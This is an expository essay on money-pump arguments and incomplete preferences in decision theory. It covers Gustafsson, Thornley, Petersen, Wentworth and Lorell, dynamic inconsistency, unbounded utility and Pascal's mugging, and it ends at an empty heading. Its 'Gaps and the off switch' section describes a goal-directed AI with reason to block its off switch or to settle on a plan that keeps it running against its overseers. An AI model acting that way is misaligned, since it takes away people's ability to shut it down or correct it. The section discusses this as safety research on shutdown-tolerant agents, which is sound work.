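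Suppose the young man is certain that he always settles such dilemmas in his mother's favour. He would then run no risk of losing his boots for nothing, yet the last step implies that the rule still forbids him to go home. Gustafsson replies to this objection that the argument doesn't depend on what the young man expects, so his certainty makes no difference. The objection would succeed if it were irrational for him to break his own tie-breaking rule later, but that again contradicts Decision-Tree Separability.

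With this rule, Gustafsson can build a pump that forces a loss. Suppose the young man also has a warm coat, and a bicycle that he would use if he lived at home. None of these things matters enough to settle his dilemma. The recruiter plans four offers, and the meeting ends as soon as he accepts one:

1. He can give up the coat and join the Resistance with his boots.
2. He can give up the coat and the boots and join.
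3. He can go home and keep the bicycle.
4. He can go home and give up the bicycle.

If he refuses all four, he joins with both the coat and the boots. He works backwards:

- At the fourth offer, he has no preference between home without the bicycle and the Resistance with all his kit. He might choose either.
- If he refuses the third offer, he might end up at home without the bicycle, which is worse than home with it. The only other possibility is the Resistance, which he doesn't prefer to home. By the rule of precaution, he accepts the third offer.
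- The second offer is therefore a choice between joining without coat or boots and going home with the bicycle. He has no preference, so he might choose either.
- If he refuses the first offer, he might lose the boots as well as the coat, and he can't get anything he prefers to joining in his boots. By the rule of precaution, he accepts the first offer.

So he hands over his coat, which he could have kept by refusing every offer. This scheme is not BI-terminating, since he might refuse the second offer and go on to the third. But Gustafsson uses a series of proofs by contradiction to show that it works even if we assume the young man is rational only at points he can reach without a mistake.

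The pump also requires the gap to be symmetrical. If losing his boots doesn't settle the dilemma in his mother's favour, then there must be some loss on her side that doesn't settle it in favour of the Resistance. Gustafsson argues that if two options are hard to compare, they should remain so after a small loss on either side.

The rule of precaution is harder to accept. Under it, the young man should go home at the third offer because he might otherwise throw away his bicycle. But that is entirely up to him, since he could refuse all four offers, or go home with the bicycle, without acting against any preference. The professor had good reason to treat her later choices as a danger, because her preferences would have pushed her into them, but the young man's preferences don't push him into any choice.

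### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley, writing as EJT in 2023, proposed a policy that avoids all these losses. Under it, an agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. The young man may go home, but he would then have turned down fighting in good boots, so he wouldn't rejoin in worn-out ones.

The policy also defeats the Precaution Money Pump. If he refuses to join without the coat, he can't accept the second offer, which is even worse. If he refuses to go home with the bicycle, he can't accept the fourth. He ends up either at home with the bicycle or in the Resistance with his coat and boots. Since he can foresee this at the start, he has no reason to give up the coat.

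Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and can use backward induction. Suppose the policy forbids Y because the agent turned down X, which it prefers to Y. If the agent prefers Y to another option Z, then it also prefers X to Z by transitivity, so the policy forbids Z as well. The agent therefore never prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one. There is always a permitted option, because an agent that could see that every later option was worse than X would have taken X.

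The proof fails without Transitivity. Suppose someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z. Once she turns down X, the policy forbids Y but allows Z, so she may have to take Z even though she prefers Y.

Like resolute choice, the policy breaks Decision-Tree Separability, since what the young man does at home depends on what he turned down earlier. But unlike the resolute game-show contestant, who may have to refuse $1 million that she wants, the young man never has to refuse anything he prefers. Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice, that it is irrational to act against one's preferences, therefore doesn't apply. Gustafsson can still object that lost options shouldn't matter. But the young man's preferences don't settle what he should do, so he needs some other way to decide, and it is hard to see what is wrong with one that protects his boots.

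Gustafsson and Thornley also have different aims. Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires Completeness, while Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. If a system can avoid losses by following a simple policy, the money pumps give us little reason to expect its preferences to be complete.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley concluded more broadly that no theorem shows that agents without a utility function pursue dominated strategies. Writers on AI safety had often said that such "coherence theorems" existed, but he found that none of the theorems they cited fits the description. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and others like it aren't about losses, the Dutch book theorems restrict only credences, and the complete class theorem assumes Completeness. Cox's theorem derives the laws of probability from conditions on degrees of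 belief and doesn't concern preferences.

Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked Completeness and so treated the absence of cycles as if it guaranteed a full ranking. Thornley doesn't count the arguments in Gustafsson's later book as theorems, because they depend on premises that may be false.

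This is partly a dispute about the word "theorem". Anyone could write Gustafsson's premises as axioms and call the result a theorem. But Thornley is right that such a theorem would apply to an AI system only if the system satisfied those axioms, including Decision-Tree Separability.

Another reply is that decision theory concerns only behaviour, and perhaps nobody watching an agent that follows Thornley's policy could tell that its preferences are incomplete. A few choices may not reveal this, but many would. Suppose the young man faced each choice hundreds of times, with a fresh start each time. He would always take good boots over bad, but would choose his mother about half the time, whichever boots were on offer. A utility function with the same amount of noise in every comparison could not explain this pattern, just as it could not explain the choices of Benavoli and colleagues' judge,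 who had no settled weights for helpfulness and caution.

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell presented a small theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). An agent moves from state to state, each action has only one possible result, and only the final state has value. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally valuable, a trivial case in which every policy is optimal.

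The young man's choices illustrate it. Suppose he has one move left, and consider three possible situations. He can end up in the Resistance in bad boots or with his mother, and he joins. He can end up with his mother or in the Resistance in good boots, and he stays with her. He can end up in the Resistance in bad boots or good ones, and he takes the good ones. If R is the Resistance in bad boots, R+ the Resistance in good boots and M his mother, these choices are optimal only if

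u(R) ≥ u(M) ≥ u(R+) ≥ u(R),

so all three utilities must be equal. Any utility function that fits his choices treats good boots as worthless.

The theorem answers the common complaint about coherence arguments that any behaviour maximises some utility function. That is true if outcomes are entire histories, but it is trivial here if only the final state counts. The theorem doesn't show that the young man loses anything. In each of the three situations, he never takes an option when he prefers the other, so he ends up with something at least as good, by his own preferences, as someone with gaps in their preferences can ask for.

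*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assigns utilities to outcomes in advance, and one commenter asks why we should expect a superintelligent system to maximise utilities of this restricted kind. As with the delivery robot that drove in circles, the answer may depend on how developers train the system.

### Two friends and a pizza

Wentworth once argued that a group of agents with veto powers could avoid exploitation without a utility function. He later changed his mind, and he and Lorell argued that a system with gaps in its preferences can do better by filling them.

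Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They swap the pizza they have for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they therefore prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have gaps between anchovy and each of these. No utility function fits their joint preferences, for the same reason none fits the young man's.

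Suppose that over 100 evenings David and John start with an anchovy pizza 75 times and a mushroom pizza 25 times. Whenever they have anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni, and David vetoes the swap. Whenever they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and John vetoes it. So they eat 75 anchovy pizzas and 25 mushroom ones.

They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. But then they would eat 25 anchovy pizzas and 75 pepperoni ones, and David might not agree to lose so much anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. John gives up his veto completely, and David gives his up with a probability of one third:

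| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Both vetoes gone | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| Randomised contract (on average) | 0 | 75 | 25 |

The randomised contract leaves the average amount of anchovy unchanged and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni, which both friends prefer.

John and David could also stand for two aims within one agent, which would then gain by changing its own preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue that some such gain is possible whenever a system prefers one option to another but has a gap between each of these and a third option. If no three options are related in this way, every gap behaves like indifference, and a utility function can represent the system's preferences. They conclude that an agent with gaps will tend to fill them.

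They admit that the argument is incomplete. It assumes that the friends have the same beliefs about which offers are coming. It also treats the friends as oddly short-sighted, since they consider future offers when they sign the contract but ignore them when they use their vetoes.

Thornley replies that the loss comes from this short-sighted veto rule, not from the gaps. Suppose the friends have a mushroom pizza and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. The veto rule leaves them with mushroom. Thornley proposes another rule, Caprice, which says that an agent should avoid any series of trades if another available series would be at least as good for each of the agent's aims and better for one. The agent may pick freely from the rest. Under Caprice, the friends would finish with anchovy or pepperoni without signing a contract.

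Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades will be available later. Thornley answered that agents can use the rule to compare gambles. Suppose the friends think there is a 50% chance that somebody will offer them pepperoni for the anchovy. If they would accept the offer with probability p, taking the anchovy amounts to a gamble with a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and anchovy otherwise. They can compare that gamble with mushroom. If they prefer the gamble, under the rule they should swap, and if they have no preference, keeping the mushroom isn't a mistake.

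One critic thought refusing the anchovy would still be a mistake, because taking it sometimes leads to pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, and otherwise to something that isn't worse. Perhaps an agent should always prefer a gamble that is better in some cases and worse in none.

But that principle leads to cycles when options are incomparable. Suppose someone has no preference between careers as a musician and as an accountant, and a dollar more or less on either salary makes no difference to that. She considers four gambles on a coin toss:

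| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Musician | Musician |
| Gamble 2 | Musician, $1 less | Accountant, $1 more |
| Gamble 3 | Accountant | Accountant |
| Gamble 4 | Accountant, $1 less | Musician, $1 more |

Gamble 1 is a dollar better than gamble 2 on heads and incomparable to it on tails. By the critic's principle, an agent with gaps in its preferences must prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. For similar reasons, it must prefer gamble 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent has good reason to reject the principle.

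Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences. But this helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B without looking ahead. There is a 50% chance that B would later have led to an improved A, and a 50% chance that A would later have led to an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement on the option it chose is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so filling the gap doesn't help.

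He seems to have the stronger argument, at least for agents that plan ahead. But Wentworth and Lorell's friends do gain something, and the Caprice rule secures that gain only by making them judge whole plans together. If they compare plans by each friend's expected utility and can randomise, the fungibility theorem implies that any plan the rule allows also maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Someone who watched them carry out one plan could therefore describe them with a single utility function. The gaps in their preferences appear only across plans, because the friends need not use the same weights each time they start afresh.

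### Gaps and the off switch

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from a practical problem in AI safety. People may want to shut down a misbehaving AI system, but a system with goals usually has a reason to prevent this, since it can't pursue its goals once it is off.

Suppose a company gives its delivery robot a single utility function, which assigns a number to shutting down now and a number to running until evening. If running scores higher, the robot has a reason to block its off switch, and if shutting down scores higher, it has a reason to press the switch itself. The designer could try to make the numbers equal, but then one extra parcel to deliver would break the tie.

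A preferential gap can remain even when one of the options improves slightly. Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between being shut down at different times, but do have preferences between outcomes in which shutdown comes at the same time. If the robot will be shut down at noon either way, it would still rather deliver ten parcels than nine. But an extra parcel would not make it prefer running until evening to shutting down at noon, just as better boots don't settle the young man's dilemma.

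This works only if the gaps last, and Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down tends to close them. Suppose the robot prefers shutting down in its charging bay to shutting down in the street, but has no preference between continuing to run and either kind of shutdown. It turns down a shutdown in the bay and keeps running. The policy now forbids it to shut down in the street, so it will always keep running instead, as if it preferred running to that kind of shutdown.

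According to Thornley, this process would be complete once, for every pair of options with a gap between them, the agent has turned down something it prefers to one of the two. The agent would then behave as if it had no gaps. Thornley expects reaching that point to take a very long time, if it ever happens.

Sami Petersen took up both problems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which aims to refute Wentworth and Lorell's claim that gaps in preferences lead agents to play dominated strategies. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent may pick any plan that is still acceptable, unless another still-acceptable plan dominated it earlier. Under this rule, the young man never goes home and then rejoins in worn-out boots, because that plan was worse from the start than staying in good boots. Petersen proves that an agent that combines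 this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss, whether its preferences would force the loss or only permit it. The result also covers uncertain events, but it assumes that the agent knows the structure of its decision tree.

Petersen argues that an agent that knows its decision tree does not drift towards complete preferences, since its later choices only carry out a plan it has already adopted. For agents that meet choices they could not foresee, Petersen proves that no gaps in their preferences close unless new options appear. Even then, the number of mutually incomparable options limits the drift, so some gaps always remain.

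A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the proposal "just frontloads" the drift towards complete preferences. On this view, the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete as soon as it picks a plan, rather than coming to do so gradually. The commenter also doesn't know how to solve the shutdown problem even if the gaps in the agent's preferences last.

This objection has some force. If a robot has no preference between plans and settles on Monday on one that keeps it running all week, its lack of preference doesn't help people who want to switch it off on Thursday. The gap lets the robot choose either a plan in which it accepts shutdown or one in which it doesn't, so designers would need a further reason to expect that it won't spend effort on controlling its off switch. Petersen's theorems rebut the narrower claim that an agent with gaps must either lose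 things it values or lose its gaps over time.

The robot may also fail to protect its gaps. An agent with a utility function usually resists changes to its goals, because the changes would lead it to do things that are worse by its present standards. But the robot might not resist being given a preference for running rather than shutting down, because its present preferences already permit the choices it would then make. Thornley regards this as a serious limitation. He suggests training agents to want to keep their current pattern of preferences, though he would not want to rely on it. Critics add that for any capable agent with gaps, one could build an equally capable agent without them, and that the second would often be simpler. If so, designers may have to work to keep the gaps even though they cause no losses.

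### Opaque sweetening

Gaps also cause trouble when an agent compares gambles. Suppose a woman has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't close it. Someone tosses a coin, out of her sight, to decide which item goes in the left box and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the left box. She may take one box. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening because she can't see which item comes with the extra dollar.

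| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 |
| Right box | Album | Egg |

A principle called Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer the left box. Each box gives her a 50% chance of the egg and a 50% chance of the album, but the left box also contains a dollar.

Under the principle of Statewise Maximality, she compares the boxes separately for each result of the toss. If the coin landed heads, she compares the egg with a dollar to the album and has no preference. If it landed tails, she compares the album with a dollar to the egg and again has no preference. The right box is therefore certain not to contain anything she likes less than what is in the left box, so she is permitted not to prefer the left box.

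The two principles can't conflict in this way if her preferences are complete. If she preferred the egg by more than a dollar, for example, the right box would give her a worse result on heads, and Statewise Maximality would not apply.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) side with Stochastic Dominance and reply to two standard arguments for Statewise Maximality. The first, the Argument from Full Information, is that she would have no preference if she could see inside the boxes, whichever way the coin had landed, so it may seem that she shouldn't have one now. The second, the Argument from the Primacy of Final Outcomes, starts from the idea that gambles matter only because of what they lead to. She will take home an egg or an album, not a gamble, and she won't prefer it to what was in the other box.

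The case for taking the dollar seems stronger, because the dollar is the only difference she knows of between the boxes. She can't see which box holds the egg and which holds the album, so everything she knows about them applies equally to both boxes. If she could see inside, she would have reasons for each that the dollar doesn't outweigh.

There is also a money pump against her if she has no preference between the boxes. Suppose she holds the left box with its dollar. Someone offers to swap it for the right box, and then to swap that for the left box without the dollar. Her preferences permit both swaps, and together they cost her a dollar. This is the Single-Souring Money Pump with gambles in place of boots and mothers. It still doesn't force her to lose the dollar, and Thornley's policy would stop her from making the second swap. But if she followed Stochastic Dominance, she would refuse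 the first swap and would not need the policy here.

Someone with gaps in her preferences can face a similar conflict over averages. Suppose a shopper has some apples and oranges but no settled rate of exchange between them. She doesn't want to trade two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between these trades would give her an average gain of one apple and one orange, so if she judges gambles by their averages, she should want the toss. But whichever way the coin lands, she will get a trade that she doesn't prefer to keeping what she has, so a principle called Negative Dominance forbids her to prefer the toss. The principle allows the woman to prefer the left box, because one possible result of that box, the egg with a dollar, is better than a possible result of the other, the egg alone.

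*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) turns a conflict of this kind into an argument against gaps themselves. It concerns which outcomes are better, not what one person prefers. Suppose that lives as a musician and as an accountant are incomparable, and that a slightly higher salary doesn't change that. Two sisters face a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | First sister an accountant, second a musician | First sister a musician, second an accountant |
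| Lottery 2 | Both accountants on a slightly higher salary | Both musicians |

Both lotteries give each sister an even chance of either career, but lottery 2 pays her slightly more if she becomes an accountant. By Stochastic Dominance, lottery 2 is therefore better for each of them. It would be strange if what is better for both sisters were not better overall, even though every possible result of lottery 1 seems incomparable to every possible result of lottery 2, which suggests that neither lottery is better.

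Only people who think that not all lives are comparable face the conflict, and they must give up one of the two lines of reasoning. If they accept Stochastic Dominance, the natural choice is to give up the step from incomparable results to incomparable lotteries. That means rejecting Negative Dominance, which they did not have to do to take the box with the dollar.

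## How a utility maximiser can still be exploited

Sartre's young man could keep his good boots without a utility function, so an agent doesn't always need one to avoid sure losses. The professor who scored her contracts was safe from the dean because her scores never changed, he made a limited number of offers, and nothing depended on chance. But when conditions like these fail, even an agent with a perfectly good utility function can lose money.

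### Utilities that change over time

Suppose a music fan has a ticket to a concert on 1 June that would give her 60 points of enjoyment. A festival on 1 July would give her 100. She gives full weight to pleasures today, half weight to those a month away, a third to those two months away and a quarter to those three months away.

| | Concert on 1 June | Festival on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Value on 1 April | 60 × 1/3 = 20 | 100 × 1/4 = 25 |
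| Value on 1 June | 60 | 100 × 1/2 = 50 |

In April she pays a ticket tout £1 to swap her concert ticket for a festival ticket. On 1 June she pays him another £1 to swap back. On each day she exactly follows the utility function she has at the time, but she ends up going to the original concert and is £2 poorer.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked when people will keep to the plan that now seems best to them, if the future turns out as they expect. In his model, they do so only if the weight they give to a pleasure falls at a constant rate as it gets further away. If the fan's weights fell by 20% a month, the ratio of the festival's value to the concert's would always be 80 to 60, whether she compared them in April or on the day. People can also give special weight to a particular date and still keep to their plans. Strotz might care more about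 champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, but that reason is as strong in March as in August.

Economists call this kind of change of mind "dynamic inconsistency". Shefrin (2025) applies the term to people who keep putting things off and to people who, like the game-show contestant, plan to take a risk and then change their minds as events unfold.

The fan can avoid the £2 loss by looking ahead. In April she can see that she would swap back in June, so she has no reason to pay for the first swap. Strotz calls this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually carry out.

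But the tout can still make money from her. Suppose she starts with the festival ticket, and he tells her that on 1 June he will offer to exchange it for a concert ticket. She knows she will accept. In April she values the festival at 25 and the concert at 20, so if £1 is worth a point to her, she will pay him £1 not to make the offer. She could have kept the festival ticket without paying by refusing the exchange in June.

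Strotz thought it rational to pay for this kind of commitment because it protects today's self from a later self with different aims. He chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he earned less interest that way, and he thought people joined savings clubs with poor returns for similar reasons.

This makes the fan's preferences harder to blame for her loss than the professor's. When Hedden compared the professor's earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, Gustafsson replied that the professor wants the same things throughout. The fan, however, comes to want different things. Strotz describes a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and two people with different aims can easily leave each other worse off without either being irrational.

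The fan could be described as having a single utility function, which gives its highest value to holding the festival ticket in April and the concert ticket in June. Carlsmith considers a similar excuse for someone who pays a dollar each time to swap an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear and the pear for an apple. He asks whether the person's values are really like that. If not, the person escapes the charge of irrationality but has still lost the money. The fan wanted to hear music, so paying to change tickets twice did her no good.

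### When changing tastes do no harm

Some people's tastes change in ways that an unchanging utility function could still describe. Suppose someone has £1,200 to spend over three months, and her utility each month is the logarithm of what she spends. She gives the current month a weight of 1 and every later month a weight of ½. In the first month she plans to spend £600 that month and £300 in each of the next two. When the second month comes, it has twice the weight of the third, so she decides to spend £400 of the remaining £600 that month and £200 in the third.

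She has broken her plan, but foreseeing this would not have changed what she spent in the first month, because with logarithmic utility the best amount to spend now doesn't depend on how she will divide the rest. Her actual spending of £600, £400 and £200 also maximises a fixed utility function that weights the three months 3, 2 and 1.

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call such behaviour effectively consistent, and find two broader classes of preferences with this property. Consumers with changing tastes are generally vulnerable to money pumps, but the paper shows that an effectively consistent consumer can't be manipulated into impoverishing herself in a market setting.

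In the first month our spender would still prefer to split the last £600 equally, and a lone seller able to hold her to that split could charge her up to about £34. But Laibson and Yariv (2007) show in *Safety in Markets* that competition protects consumers from many forms of such exploitation.

### Infinitely many good bets

An agent with a stable utility function can still be exploited if the function has no upper limit. *An airtight Dutch book* (McGee, 1999) presents an infinite series of bets for such an agent. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version in which someone will toss a coin until it lands tails. A blank means that nothing changes hands.

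| | Never tails | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | +$3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | | −$4 | +$9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | | −$10 | +$21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | | −$22 | +$45 |

The list continues forever. Each loss from bet 2 on is $2 more than twice the previous loss, and each gain is $3 more than twice the previous gain.

Suppose a gambler values every extra dollar equally, however many she has. The chance of never getting tails is zero, so bet 1 is worth $1.50 to her. Bet 2 is worth ¼ × $9 − ½ × $4 = $0.25, and each later bet is worth half as much as the one before. Every bet is favourable, but if she takes them all she loses $1 whatever happens. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 2, she wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3.

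Her credences are ordinary probabilities, so the converse Dutch book theorem would protect her if there were finitely many bets. The theorem's proof adds up the bets' expected values, which here come to $2, even though the whole set of bets is worth −$1.

The first ten bets are together worth almost $2, although the gambler has a 99.8% chance of losing $1. Nearly all their value comes from a chance of about one in a thousand of winning $3,069. As she adds more bets, the big win becomes larger and less likely, and with infinitely many bets it disappears, along with the value it contributed.

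If the gambler chooses all her bets at once, Arntzenius and colleagues have a good answer. She is choosing between whole sets of bets, and taking none is better than taking a set that is certain to lose. Each bet looks worth adding, but that doesn't mean she has to take them all. Similarly, Eve didn't have to take every piece of Satan's apple, even though each piece was worth taking.

This doesn't settle how many bets the gambler should take, since ten are better than nine and eleven are better than ten. In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to naming the largest whole number. He would accept some enormous finite number of bets and not worry that he could have accepted one more.

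### Offers that come one at a time

Gustafsson considers an exploiter who offers an agent more and more money. The agent can refuse the next offer and leave with what she has, but if she accepts every offer forever, she has to return all the money and pay something extra.

He argues that foresight protects her. If she were rationally required to accept every offer, she could predict that she would accept all the later ones. Accepting the first would then lead to a loss and refusing it would not, so she should refuse it. She therefore can't be rationally required to accept them all. A more cautious form of backward induction implies that she isn't rationally permitted to accept them all either. Under this rule, she avoids an option if rational choices after it could lead to something worse than any rational result of the alternative.

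Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should stop before taking any money. Any later stopping point would be arbitrary, because when she reached it she would have no good reason to stop there instead of one step later. Stopping at the start gives up a sure gain, but he counts an agent as exploited only if she pays for something she could have kept without paying, so missing a gain is not exploitation.

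That answers the objection that money-pump arguments count against everyone with a utility function. But the agent still does much worse than someone who arbitrarily stops after a million offers.

Foresight helps here because refusing an offer ends the series. Eve can't end it that way if Satan offers her the pieces one by one and continues whatever she says. If she is certain that her choice about one piece won't affect her later choices, each piece is worth taking. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she should then take every piece, even though she will be expelled.

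Eve would be safe if she could bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more. Merely intending to stop there is not enough on their view, because the next piece will still look worth taking when she gets to it. They hold that people who can't bind themselves may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Defenders of resolute choice would reply that Eve can simply keep to her plan.

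### A sure loss in two choices

Two choices can be enough to exploit an agent with unbounded utility. In another example from Arntzenius and colleagues, two friends agree to share their winnings from a lottery with two tickets, A and B. One ticket is always worth twice as much as the other. There is a 25% chance that the values are $1 and $2, and each further pair ($2 and $4, $4 and $8, and so on) is three quarters as likely as the one before.

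The organisers tell one friend the value of A. For a cent, she can have B's value minus A's added to her bank account, or taken out of it if the difference is negative. They tell the other friend the value of B and offer him the reverse deal.

If she learns that A is worth $8, there is a 3/7 chance that B is worth $16 and a 4/7 chance that it is worth $4. On average B is worth about $9.14, so she pays. B would look better than A whatever value she learned for A, and A looks better than B to her friend for the same reason. Both pay, the two deals cancel out, and together they lose two cents.

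They can foresee all this, and they want exactly the same thing. But even if they agree to refuse, each will find it better to pay when the time comes, so they need a way to bind themselves to the agreement.

The loss is possible only because the tickets' value has no upper limit. If no ticket could be worth more than $1,024, a friend who saw a $1,024 ticket would know that the other was worth only $512, and would refuse the deal. An upper limit on utility helps in a similar way, because someone close to the limit gains little by doubling her money but can lose a lot by halving it.

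### What a limit on utility would cost

Arntzenius and colleagues don't want to require such a limit, because it would rule out preferences that seem perfectly coherent. In their example, Methuselah prefers any chance of extra life, however small, to a dollar, as long as the extra life is long enough. No utility function with an upper limit fits this preference. If he valued even endless life at less than a million times as much as a dollar, for example, he would refuse to pay a dollar for a one-in-a-million chance of it.

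Yudkowsky objects that a limit on utility also distorts choices between good prospects. Someone with such a limit would eventually prefer a 50% chance of a decillion units of fun to a 49.99% chance of unimaginably more. This happens once a decillion units provides more than 99.98% of the highest possible utility, because the larger prize can then add almost nothing.

Limiting utility doesn't solve every problem with infinite offers either. Satan's apple, for example, involves only a finite amount of apple. Yudkowsky also imagines someone whose utility can't exceed the value of $1. An exploiter could offer to exchange her 50 cents today for 75 cents tomorrow, then for 87.5 cents the day after, and so on. If she always accepted, she would never get anything. Neel Krishnaswami suggests in reply that she should also discount the future and require a minimum payment for each delay. The exploiter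 would then eventually be unable to offer her enough to accept another delay.

Small stakes can also lead to a sure loss if the agent's credences are unusual. Arntzenius and colleagues describe an angel, Gabriel, who believes that God will choose one of infinitely many planets and that each has the same infinitesimal chance. For every planet n, Gabriel agrees to pay Satan $2 if God chooses it and to receive $1/2ⁿ if not. Each bet looks favourable because he is almost certain to win it. But he must lose $2 on one bet and win less than $1 in total on the others.

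Gabriel could avoid this by accepting only credences that add up properly over infinitely many possibilities as well as finitely many. That would mean giving up the idea that every planet is equally likely.

### Pascal's mugging

An agent with unbounded utility can also lose money to a single offer with finite stakes. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines the philosopher Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal's utility is the number of happy days in his life, with no upper limit, so 2,000 days are exactly twice as good to him as 1,000. He has 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day.

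The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance of this, so he refuses. The mugger then promises 2,000 times the wallet's value. Pascal replies that the mugger is much less likely to pay such a large sum, and probably doesn't have it.

So the mugger claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite reward. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and will keep any promise he makes, at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected gain is

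10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal hands over his wallet.

He may have been wrong to drop his earlier objection. If his credence fell as fast as the promises grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. He might also think it just as likely that another powerful being would reward him for keeping his wallet.

These replies work best against a stranger with an absurd story. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a present-day pub, where the mugger asks for a pint. The mugger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a realistic, though minute, credence that an everyday action could affect it. It is harder to assign zero credence to such a possibility, or to assume that an opposite possibility exactly balances it.

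Pascal gives up his wallet for a chance that he values at 100 times as much, so by his own standards he isn't being exploited. The professor, by contrast, paid for a contract she could have kept for nothing. Pascal will almost certainly get nothing in return, but someone who passes up saving one life for a 1% chance of saving 1,000 will almost certainly save no one. Carlsmith defends that person's choice because the possible gain is large enough to be worth the risk.

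Pascal also differs from the tenant by the river, who would pay £50 to remove even the smallest risk of a distant flat. For any fixed reward, Pascal would keep his wallet if the chance were small enough. With 10¹⁸ days on offer, he would keep it if the chance were below 10⁻¹⁸, but the mugger succeeds because he can always raise the reward.

This hardly helps someone who wanted a utility function to protect her savings. If the mugger came back on 1,000 nights with the same offer, Pascal would pay every time. Even if each promise had a separate chance of coming true, his chance of ever receiving anything would be about one in ten trillion.

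A low enough limit on utility would stop him from paying. If no reward could be worth more than a quadrillion happy days to him, the mugger's best promise would have an expected value of only a tenth of a day. Carlsmith's best guess is that some such limit resolves cases like this, although he hasn't worked it out and doesn't expect to like it. He is happy to act on a 1% chance, but he doesn't know where to draw the line between reasonable gambles and ones like Pascal's.

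### A seller who predicts the buyer

So far the agents have agreed on how to calculate expected utility. Philosophers disagree about how to calculate it when someone else has predicted what the agent will do.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box, or take both that box and an open one with $1,000 in it. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theorists evaluate each choice using probabilities conditional on making it. They take only the closed box, because people who do so usually find $1 million. Causal decision theorists hold fixed whatever their choice can't affect. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so they take both boxes.

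Causal theorists admit that they usually leave with less than people who take one box. As Schwarz describes the case, taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Most people who take one box still end up with a million dollars, but on this view that is because the predictor rewards irrational people.

That defence is harder to use when a causal decision theorist could have walked away without losing anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy, and both know her predictions are right 75% of the time.

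Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he can expect to lose 25 cents (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An evidential theorist buys nothing.

A causal theorist decides using his credences about yesterday's prediction. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. Each box is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, so he gives box 1 a chance of p₀ + p₂ of being full, and box 2 a chance of p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a chance of ½ or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents and buys a box. As soon as he has paid, he realises that his box is probably empty.

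According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, the seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer about what is in the boxes, because a separate predictor could fill them and hand them to the seller unopened.

One more offer makes the loss certain. On Monday, after the predictions are fixed, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if he refuses, and on Monday he treats that choice as a fact to predict. He expects the purchase to cost him 25 cents, so he pays the 20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

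### The causal theorist's replies

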